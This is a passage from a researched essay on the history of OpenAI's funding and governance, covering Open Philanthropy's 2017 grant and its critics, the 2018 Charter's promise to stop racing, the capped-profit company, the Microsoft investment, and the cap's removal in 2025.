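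A commenter called Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei, replied that the other major players were companies or government bodies and could not take donations. Open Philanthropy had also said openly that it was not looking for the best charity by a uniform standard. It made risky bets, and its grants were not prizes in a fair competition. These points answer the complaint about fairness better than the complaint about checking. Hoffman was less troubled by the friendships, because he thought Open Philanthropy had just as many conflicts of interest when it funded MIRI. He worried more about a strategy of giving lots of money to whoever already had the most to influence them.

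### Sixty times MIRI's grant

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, a sixtieth of what it gave OpenAI. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant. By Hoffman's count, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Relative to each organisation's budget, though, Open Philanthropy gave more to MIRI than to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the October grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, states an aim of covering about half of MIRI's annual budget. That implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million a year, so a grant the size of OpenAI's would have given MIRI about four times its budget each year.

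In the same explanation, Open Philanthropy said it had kept the 2016 grant small because it doubted the value of MIRI's research, found its technical quality hard to judge, and feared that a large grant "might signal a stronger endorsement from us than was warranted". By October 2017, a machine-learning researcher it trusted had reviewed one piece of MIRI's work very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had made enough other grants in the field that it worried less about the signal.

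When Open Philanthropy made a grant in 2016, it believed that outsiders would treat a grant's size as a judgement on the recipient. It did not mention this concern when it explained the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times larger.

### If OpenAI's research leads to superintelligence

In early April 2017, Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not the work at OpenAI and DeepMind was leading to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Hoffman considered both possibilities because nobody knew which research would lead there.

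Hoffman also considered the case in which the work was on the way. He wrote that DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead, which would have let it stop and check its work before doing anything really dangerous. Now that OpenAI was a credible competitor, DeepMind had less time to do so. Each team would trust itself more than the other, so if one saw its rival hurrying, it might release an AI that was probably safe to forestall one that it thought probably wasn't. Hoffman also made the diffusion charge against OpenAI's publications, and referred readers to Alexander and Bostrom for the details. Like Alexander, he was mainly worried about a hard takeoff.

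Several commenters objected that Hoffman had the wrong picture of the field. One listed Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which were doing advanced research before OpenAI existed. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the effect of a new team depends heavily on how many teams already exist. With capabilities public and µ and *e* both at 1, adding a second team, the case Hoffman described, raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 67%. Adding a sixth, the case the commenter described, raises it only from 83% to 86%.

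Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind, but he pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also named DeepMind as OpenAI's only clear peer. The grant and the criticism of it therefore both depended on the assumption that OpenAI was one of only two laboratories that mattered. If it was one of six, a seat on its board was less valuable and its entry into the race was less dangerous.

Another commenter, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was coming but blamed DeepMind for most of it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then won 60 games out of 60 against other professionals. Schreiber expected the governments of China, Japan and Korea to respond, because Go matters deeply in those countries. Someone else added that AlphaGo had been a stated reason for a Korean programme of AI investment. DeepMind's effect may therefore have been larger than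 OpenAI's, though OpenAI's was not necessarily small. Schreiber's point undermines Hoffman's baseline, because DeepMind would still have been provoking competitors if OpenAI had not existed.

Christiano also replied, speaking for himself rather than OpenAI. He agreed that coordinating *N* + 1 groups is generally harder than coordinating *N*, but he thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. He found it nearly as plausible that a sufficiently well-intentioned new group would make coordination easier. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Elon Musk's place, believing that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, and whether he would have left AI development to them on the grounds that another player makes things worse. Christiano suspected that the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than its rivals to making AI go well.

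The question rightly puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. Hoffman's argument applies to any new laboratory, while Christiano's works only for an unusually careful one, and in 2017 there was little evidence about how OpenAI would behave under pressure. In June, Aceso Under Glass returned to the thread with a link to joint safety research by OpenAI and DeepMind on training AI systems from people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. This was evidence that rivals could cooperate, though neither had to give up a lead to do it.

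On the diffusion charge, Christiano thought that access to the AI results of 2017 would have little effect on who could compete later, and that hardware and researchers would matter more. OpenAI (2024), in an account of its dispute with Musk, wrote that it had reached a similar conclusion in early 2017, when it realised that AGI would need vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. This counts against the idea that a careless group could take the lead just by downloading published work, but it doesn't rule out a smaller harm. On LessWrong, where Hoffman cross-posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one commenter thought that two free OpenAI toolkits, Gym and Universe, had probably made the world slightly worse by slightly speeding up research.

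### If it does not

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, its products might benefit the world, and he was glad for OpenAI to share them. But he objected that OpenAI presented ordinary capabilities research as a route to *safe* superintelligence, which drew resources away from places such as MIRI and FHI that worked on the real problem.

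Besides the money, he thought OpenAI would now get a good share of the limited time Karnofsky had for AI safety. He also expected that people who had just become worried about AI would look for somewhere to work and find a field whose public image came from a capabilities laboratory.

Christiano studied the alignment of what he called "prosaic" AI, systems built with roughly existing methods. Constantin saw nothing wrong with working on an easier problem first, but she worried that because OpenAI was the biggest and most visible institution in AI safety, technical people would come to think the easier problem was the whole problem. She thought they would also want to believe this, because if AI safety is much like ordinary machine learning, a researcher can move into it and back out without hurting their career. She expected the real solution to need entirely new fields of mathematics or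 computer science, which few people would create if they thought the existing tools were enough.

Christiano said this misdescribed the dispute because, as he understood it, MIRI thought his approach was impossible, not too easy. He thought it had about an even chance of working, and argued that people should try the easier approaches thoroughly before rallying the community behind a very hard one. Zvi Mowshowitz, another rationalist writer, thought both descriptions were right, because he considered Christiano's approach far easier than MIRI's and unlikely to work.

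Hoffman put the chance that MIRI was right above 50%. He thought that if Christiano was right instead, AI safety didn't need to be a separate field, because the work would be part of making AI useful. The joint research with DeepMind gives this some support, since training on human judgements later became a standard step in making chatbots that people want to use. But a method can improve both safety and usefulness, and a company may still neglect safety work that doesn't improve its product.

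Hoffman suspected that OpenAI's prominence would eventually make it harder for organisations like MIRI to raise funds. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI six months later, sooner than it had planned, then gave it $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI might have received even more if OpenAI had not existed, but Open Philanthropy did not drop MIRI in favour of OpenAI. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Karnofsky's time or for the researchers who chose OpenAI over MIRI.

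Hoffman's belief that OpenAI's work was probably irrelevant to superintelligence now looks wrong. Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that AI may be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If those estimates are even roughly right, the essay's racing charge mattered more than its diversion charge.

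It also helps Open Philanthropy's case. A board seat would have wasted Karnofsky's time if OpenAI were irrelevant, but it could have been very valuable if OpenAI became a leading laboratory. Hoffman's two possibilities cover every possible result of OpenAI's research, but they don't settle whether a funder should want influence over it. OpenAI might have been speeding up a race that was going to happen anyway, and a careful director might still have done more good than the $30 million did harm.

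Some commenters defended OpenAI in similar terms. Jeffrey Ladish argued that whoever eventually builds AGI needs to have taken safety research seriously, and that MIRI and FHI could not make that happen because they produced nothing that impressed AI researchers as much as real advances in the field. Hoffman answered that researchers would have to do safety work and not just use the language of safety, which was losing its meaning. OpenAI, for instance, implied that giving everyone access to AI was a safety measure.

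Others told Hoffman that the "Open" in the name no longer meant much in practice. He thought critics should still judge OpenAI by its public promises. In his view, something has gone wrong if experts stay quiet about an announced plan they consider harmful because insiders have hinted that the organisation doesn't mean it. He had asked many people in the community about OpenAI. They often tried to construct a case for it, but he found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as originally conceived was a good idea.

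### What the seat cost

Some people thought Open Philanthropy had got a bargain, because it got a seat on OpenAI's board for 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. If $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have given up the seat mainly for something else, which he thought was the visible endorsement of a leading funder of AI safety.

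One commenter said they had never met anybody who concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman was thinking of people who would arrive later, such as someone deciding in a year's time where to give money. That person would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as approval. They would also see that the same funder supported MIRI and the other safety groups, and that none of those groups had spoken out clearly against OpenAI. This would look like a consensus, though Hoffman had found none when he asked people in private.

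Aceso Under Glass thought Hoffman was treating everything as a matter of status without having shown that status was the motive, and offered two hypothetical alternatives. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a board seat for free, and charged for it only so that it could turn other people away. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found no other group that could absorb it. Hoffman thought the first explanation was probably partly true but fitted his own account. The second conflicted with Open Philanthropy's statement that the partnership was the point of the grant. Hoffman noticed that most of the alternatives people offered him would mean somebody was misleading the public about the deal.

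Aceso Under Glass objected even more strongly to the idea that supporting one organisation devalues the rest. Hoffman had said the grant was just large enough to be a put-down to the other safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Aceso Under Glass replied that this can happen, but that the claim needs evidence and people do damage when they assume it. The thread contained little evidence. Another commenter remembered several comments on the site Hacker News calling the grant a slap in the face for MIRI, which had received a sixtieth as much, but could no longer link to them.

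Aceso Under Glass also pointed out that if OpenAI increases the risk of catastrophe, funding it is a mistake whatever Open Philanthropy got in return. Likewise, if OpenAI was good for safety, a later donor who took the grant as a recommendation would have been right to do so. The objection that the grant endorsed OpenAI therefore depends partly on Hoffman's first essay, because an endorsement does harm only to the extent that OpenAI doesn't deserve it.

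Still, Open Philanthropy had also worried about the mechanism he described when it considered MIRI. Christiano seems to have had a similar concern in 2026, when he wrote that joining the board was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Open Philanthropy published no such disclaimer in 2017, and it called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us".

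### How much money OpenAI really had

The objection that has held up best came from a commenter named Kelsey, who pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had only been pledged and that it might have much less in the bank. If so, $30 million could be a significant share of the money it could spend.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of about $133 million from 2016 to 2021. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a little over a fifth of that total, and $8 million less than OPB's figure for Musk.

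The yearly figures make the grant look larger still. The last column assumes that Open Philanthropy paid on schedule:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | $10 million as a share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | no grant yet |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

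When Open Philanthropy offered $10 million a year, OpenAI had just spent $11.2 million in its first full year. That amount would have covered about two-thirds of OpenAI's salaries in 2017. OpenAI's spending fell sharply in 2019 because most of its work moved to a new company.

This removes the main step in Hoffman's second essay. He inferred that OpenAI was getting some hidden benefit because the grant itself was small, but the grant was large. A laboratory that had spent $11 million the year before had an obvious reason to want $10 million a year, so its agreement can be explained without a theory about status. Newcomers may still have taken the grant as a recommendation, since that depends on what they saw and not on OpenAI's motives, but this would have been a side effect of an ordinary donation.

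The same figures strengthen the complaint in Hoffman's first essay. When Kelsey raised the question of pledges, Hoffman replied that if the grant was large for OpenAI, his earlier objection applied, because "substantially scaling up an organization with a mission of increasing AI risk" was a strange way to promote safety. He had assumed that the money didn't make OpenAI bigger and looked for another harm, but OpenAI's growth was probably the more serious one.

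It's harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the grant. It was more than a year old and had famous founders, so it would almost certainly have survived. It might have asked its other donors for more or sought investors earlier. But the grant turned out to be well timed. By OpenAI's account, Musk withheld funding in late 2017 during a dispute over control of a planned for-profit company, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries and operations. Musk left the board in February 2018. A donor committed to $10 million a year must have been especially valuable then, though no one at Open Philanthropy could have known that in March 2017.

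OpenAI already thought it would need billions of dollars a year, so $30 million was very little by comparison. The grant could help keep a research group together until larger funding arrived, but it could not pay for AGI. If it sped up AI much, it probably did so by giving the researchers time to run more experiments before they had to impress an investor, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many months that saved.

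### What came of it

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad if nothing else changes, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall, which he called highly debatable. He guessed that without OpenAI, another company would have been doing similar things with less interest in the risks. He also thought people should judge the grant separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. He did not count it among the organization's worse grants.

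His guess about another company is the usual reply to the charge of racing, and no one can test it. His point about early decisions should be easier to check, but there is little public evidence. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit company and took Microsoft's money, but it isn't publicly known what he argued for in board meetings or whether he changed anything. According to accounts from the funder's side, which are general, he pressed the other directors to spend time on safety and governance.

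Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant at a similar scale. According to ProPublica, contributions to the OpenAI nonprofit fell to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. By then OpenAI had investors, so $10 million a year from a charity would have bought much less attention.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start a competitor. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Many people regarded her as Karnofsky's successor, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have had any formal right to fill his seat.

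In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner left the board.

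## OpenAI's Charter, capped-profit company and Microsoft deal, 2018–2019

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, which promised to limit its part in any race to AGI. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a company that could pay investors, who would profit if OpenAI won such a race, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board throughout this period. Rationalists and effective altruists wrote very little about any of this at the time, and much of what they wrote was favourable.

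### The promise to stop competing

In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. It feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would therefore stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

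OpenAI's promise to drop out and help a leading rival is a good answer to the charge of racing, if OpenAI keeps its word. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team skimps on safety only because a rival might overtake it. If the rival drops out and helps, the leader can take every precaution. The promise might help even before then, because a leader who expects the other team to stand aside has less reason to hurry.

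A leading lab could rely on the Charter's pledge to assist it only if it knew who would decide when the pledge applied, and OpenAI did not say who that would be. Whoever decided would have to estimate a rival's chance of success, probably without seeing its unpublished work. Even people within one lab disagreed about such things. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and that their estimates differed widely, with half the lab betting on some time within 15 years.

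Someone would also have to decide whether the rival was value-aligned. Altman had proposed OpenAI because he wanted "someone other than Google" to build AGI first. If DeepMind had come close, OpenAI could have kept competing without breaking the letter of the Charter by concluding that a lab owned by Google was not value-aligned.

That condition also limits how much the promise could achieve, though it makes sense not to help a reckless project. In the race model, teams that would not much mind losing to each other already take more safety precautions, even without a promise. The worst races are between teams that distrust each other, and OpenAI had promised nothing about those.

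The promise also did not cover the years before the final stretch of AGI development. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. It therefore meant to compete hard until somebody else was perhaps two years from AGI. Ben Hoffman's complaint in 2017 had been partly about what such competition would do to DeepMind's lead in the meantime.

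The Charter dealt better with the criticism that OpenAI's openness would spread AI capabilities too widely. OpenAI now said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, as Sutskever had told Musk privately in January 2016.

On LessWrong, one commenter called the Charter "pretty encouraging", since OpenAI's goals had seemed dubious or confusing a few years earlier, but had no idea how well the organisation would stick to its principles. Another thought the Charter was incredibly good and important news, was puzzled that nobody on the site seemed to be mentioning it, and wondered whether the enthusiasm was naive.

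As far as is known, OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board was trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman as chief executive. The board was therefore seeking a new leader rather than standing aside for a project that had got ahead.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared them with the Charter and found no mention of the Charter's promise to step aside. OpenAI still expected that it might have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, a looser commitment to cooperate. If OpenAI is roughly right about how soon AI may automate AI research, it dropped the promise around the time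 the promise might have begun to apply. By then one of its main competitors was Anthropic, which also presents itself as a safety-conscious project.

### A ceiling on profits

OpenAI (2019) announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to grow much faster than it had first planned. It would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Donors had given the nonprofit $49.9 million in 2018, so it was not going to raise billions from them.

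An ordinary company could raise that kind of money, but its investors would own whatever it earned, which might be an enormous amount if it built AGI. OpenAI instead created a capped-profit company controlled by its original nonprofit. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and thought that if it succeeded, it would bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

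Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore receive at most $1 billion. How soon the stake would reach that ceiling depends on what OpenAI was worth when the investor bought it. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* guessed $3 billion or less. At $3 billion, $10 million buys one three-hundredth of the company, and the stake reaches the cap when the company is worth $300 billion:

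| Value of OpenAI | Value of the stake | Investor's share | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $300 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $1.67 billion | $1 billion | $0.67 billion |
| $3 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

These figures leave out dilution. When a company sells new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the whole. If later sales halved the investor's fraction, OpenAI would have to be worth $600 billion before the cap limited the investor's return.

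OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the cap as a safety measure as well as a way of sharing wealth. OpenAI reasoned that a company whose shareholders can't gain without limit has less reason to risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The table shows that this works once OpenAI is worth $300 billion, because the first investors then gain nothing from a gamble that might make it worth $3 trillion. But as the company grows from $30 billion to $300 billion, their stake grows tenfold, as it would in any other company. The cap did nothing to slow OpenAI down during that growth, when it would be competing for staff, customers and computing power.

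Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email of 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email was published among the court documents that GeekWire examined. The EA Forum commenter, writing later, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, thought the cap had always been too low.

The nonprofit's control was supposed to matter whatever the company's size. Its board ran the company, whose first legal duty was to the Charter. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as over payouts. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and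 Sutskever. The five from outside the company included Karnofsky and Reid Hoffman.

OpenAI also repeated and strengthened the Charter's promise, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if its investors got less money or none, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. It said its daily work would not change and that it would develop new technology, not commercial products. It hoped to work out how to produce a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

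### What Microsoft bought

On 22 July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies would develop new supercomputing technology for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

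OpenAI could not spend all of the $1 billion as it liked. The Next Web's *The AI community's reaction to Microsoft's 1bn investment in OpenAI is priceless* quoted a *New York Times* report that Microsoft might pay over as long as a decade, and that the money would flow back into Microsoft's business as OpenAI bought computing power.

Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as a partnership founded on shared values of "trustworthiness and empowerment". Its executives' private reasons had more to do with Google. They discussed the investment six weeks before the announcement in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange that became evidence in an antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had been dismissive of AI laboratories while they competed to play games. When Google used the same infrastructure to build language models, he looked into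 how far behind Microsoft was and "got very, very worried".

Scott measured the gap using BERT, Google's published language model. Microsoft's engineers already had the design, but their infrastructure was so poor that they took about six months to train a copy. Google had built BERT at least six months before they started, so it had a year to put the model into its products and move on to bigger ones. Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email to Hood as a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this".

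Evidence from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 fits this account. According to GeekWire, Scott and Hood sent Microsoft's board a confidential memo in June 2019 asking it to approve the investment. In the memo, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft needed to build. Google already had such demand from its own researchers.

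These documents support the charge of racing better than any evidence the critics had in 2019. Microsoft thought it was years behind, and the deal with OpenAI gave it a faster way to catch up. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. By 2026, a Microsoft executive put the company's total spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion.

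They don't show that Microsoft would have stayed out of the race otherwise. The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wanted the company to build its own AI instead of betting on OpenAI, and without the deal it might well have done so, though more slowly. Google's progress had alarmed Scott, although OpenAI was also one of the laboratories whose ambition had impressed him. The deal most likely brought a very rich competitor to the front some years early. Nobody can say how many years, because that depends on how well Microsoft would have done alone.

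Microsoft's interests also weakened the safeguards that OpenAI had announced in March. Hood pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return on its investment. The cap did not apply to Azure income, so Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a reason to want OpenAI to grow as fast as possible whether or not the cap ever took effect.

Microsoft also got a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 listed approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and any merger. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. OpenAI had said in March that it was willing to merge with a safer project even if investors lost everything. From July, it apparently needed its largest investor's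 permission to do so. OpenAI could have argued that the Charter overrode Microsoft's rights, or assisted a rival without merging, and a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. But the veto made OpenAI's promise even harder for a rival to rely on.

One term did protect the nonprofit's claim to the most powerful technology. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026). Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's own board would declare when that had happened. The clause gave the board bargaining power, but it also gave Microsoft a reason to maximize its profit from pre-AGI technology.

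### Few doubts in public

The sharpest early doubt on record came from inside Microsoft. In March 2018, after learning that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, Scott wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort to gather machine-learning talent so that OpenAI could build something closed and profitable on it. Scott played this down when he testified in 2026, saying that the donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman and that he was only asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching. He later learned that Hoffman was investing in the new company.

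There was almost no discussion on the forums where one might expect the existential-risk community to object. *OpenAI LP*, a LessWrong post linking to the March announcement, has no comments. In July, EdoArad (2019) linked to the Microsoft news on the EA Forum, in *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI*, and got two replies. One commenter guessed that Microsoft would recover much of its billion through Azure, and thought OpenAI was "trying to give the appearance" that the nonprofit board was still in charge. The other raised a mild form of the diversion charge, concerned that OpenAI would shift resources from safety to commercial applications, but considered this fair, and probably correct, once a company has shareholders who expect a return. Neither commenter mentioned a race.

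People may have said more in private, but there was plenty of public criticism elsewhere. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) mocked OpenAI for switching sectors "willy-nilly". Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, contrasted the Microsoft deal with the lab's origins. According to The Next Web, the AI researcher Stephen Merity argued that only OpenAI's own promises held it to its nonprofit roots.

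*So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post by the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan, gives the best contemporary description of the quarrel. Irpan wrote it the day after the March announcement but did not share it widely at the time, because "lots of people were yelling". Irpan was not much worried about AI, gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045, and thought most safety research wasn't worth the effort on those odds.

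Irpan described two camps. One felt betrayed because OpenAI was supposed to stand above the profit motive, and the field now had one fewer nonprofit. They asked what would stop OpenAI from restructuring again, whether the 100-fold cap might later become 1,000-fold, and whether directors with stakes in the company might use their wealth to take over the board. The other camp generally believed that AGI might come soon, and saw the company as a necessary evil that would give OpenAI a real chance of building it and a say in policy.

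Irpan thought the two camps misunderstood each other. Supporters kept explaining OpenAI's argument to critics who already understood it but doubted that OpenAI believed it. The critics thought OpenAI talked about AGI to raise money for computers.

This may explain why the existential-risk community was so quiet. Its members took AGI seriously, so they were more likely to find the case for raising billions persuasive. The people who distrusted OpenAI mostly thought AGI was far off, so they had no reason to complain that OpenAI was bringing it closer. To accuse OpenAI LP of racing, someone had to believe OpenAI's forecast and still reject its plan. Ben Hoffman had taken that position seriously in 2017, but hardly anyone seems to have argued for it publicly in 2019.

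Irpan argued that if AGI came soon, it would be good that OpenAI had raised the money, because a company with an AGI safety team would be among those developing it. If AGI didn't come soon, some investors would lose money and the world would get some interesting research. He left out the possibility that the money itself would affect how soon AGI came. He also argued that profit-making companies can care about extinction, since "You can't make money if you're dead". But every team in the race model wants to survive, and they still take terrible risks when they think a rival will. Irpan partly conceded this in a later note on the post, saying that coordination gets much harder when profits are involved.

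A fuller debate took place on LessWrong in August 2020, in a thread about whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk. One participant said that adding economic incentives seemed "dangerous by default". The other agreed but found OpenAI's safeguards basically adequate, and had once spent an hour trying to improve on the structure without thinking of anything. This participant ranked the profit cap low among the safeguards and the nonprofit board's control first, because investors did not choose the board's members as they would in a normal company. The participant also argued that the new structure had prevented OpenAI from becoming an ordinary for-profit, which would have been worse.

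They disagreed about how profit might lead to a disaster. The defender argued that a cigarette company can profit while other people get cancer, but an AGI disaster, like a bomb that ignited the atmosphere, would also kill the people who took the risk. Even in wartime, the defender added, people had been willing to abandon plans that had a serious chance of destroying humanity. The sceptic accepted the comparison but doubted that there would be a clear warning, because commercial pressure might push a laboratory slightly further each time while everything still looked fine. I find no reply in the exchange that fully answers this objection.

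 The physicists who worried about the atmosphere could at least do a calculation beforehand, and nobody has an equivalent one for AGI.

### Secrecy and image

In February 2020 Karen Hao published an account of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, based on three days at its office and nearly three dozen interviews. Hao found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it worked in private. Hao wrote that competition and the constant need for money had worn away OpenAI's founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that it had become "obsessed with maintaining secrecy", protecting its image and keeping its employees loyal.

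Effective altruists discussed the article in the EA Forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Several were hostile to it. One agreed with Rao Kambhampati, a senior AI researcher who had previously criticised OpenAI, that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another thought the only response needed was not to trust Hao in future.

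Others thought the community was not listening. One commenter wrote that the name OpenAI would lead people to expect openness, whatever the organisation's Charter said, and that much of its publicity was exaggerated. The commenter cited the Microsoft announcement, in which OpenAI described a computing platform "which will scale to AGI" without adding "we hope". Someone replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and the field in general.

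Many of Hao's sources were anonymous, so readers in 2020 could not check much of what they said. Court documents have since supported parts of Hao's account. Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the goal people cited most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had said they needed to reach to justify Microsoft's next investment. In 2019 OpenAI had hoped to postpone the question of returns until it had built safe AGI.

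Microsoft also saw some value in OpenAI's image. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 listed a "halo effect" for Azure among the benefits of hosting OpenAI, and described the laboratory as a nonprofit with no need to generate a financial return. This is a commercial version of the endorsement charge, in which a nonprofit's reputation helps sell cloud computing.

### The end of the cap

The safeguard the LessWrong defender had ranked highest failed its main test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did. By the following evening, its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Altman then asked Nadella and Scott about possible new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella said at the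 trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him.

The nonprofit formally had full control throughout, but control of a laboratory gives little real power if the staff can leave together and a rich partner is ready to hire them. Weiss (2026), a legal scholar, similarly argues that outsiders appointed to guard a start-up's mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors.

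In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure, which it had created to raise billions and now saw as an obstacle to raising more. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual governance. The article points out that this contradicts earlier reporting that one of the funding rounds was oversubscribed. A further round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, depended on removing the structure.

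*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (Garrison, 2025) reported that regulators let OpenAI remove its profit caps, subject to certain conditions. When the conversion closed on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to dismiss the company's directors but became a minority shareholder. The conversion had also required approval from Microsoft, which ended up with about 27% of the company.

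The deal valued OpenAI at $500 billion. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion in 2019, as the commenter estimated, the first investors would have reached their cap at a valuation of $300 billion, ignoring dilution. On that estimate, OpenAI abolished the cap at about the point where it would have begun to limit their returns. The people who asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap were right to ask, though they underestimated the change, since OpenAI removed the cap altogether.

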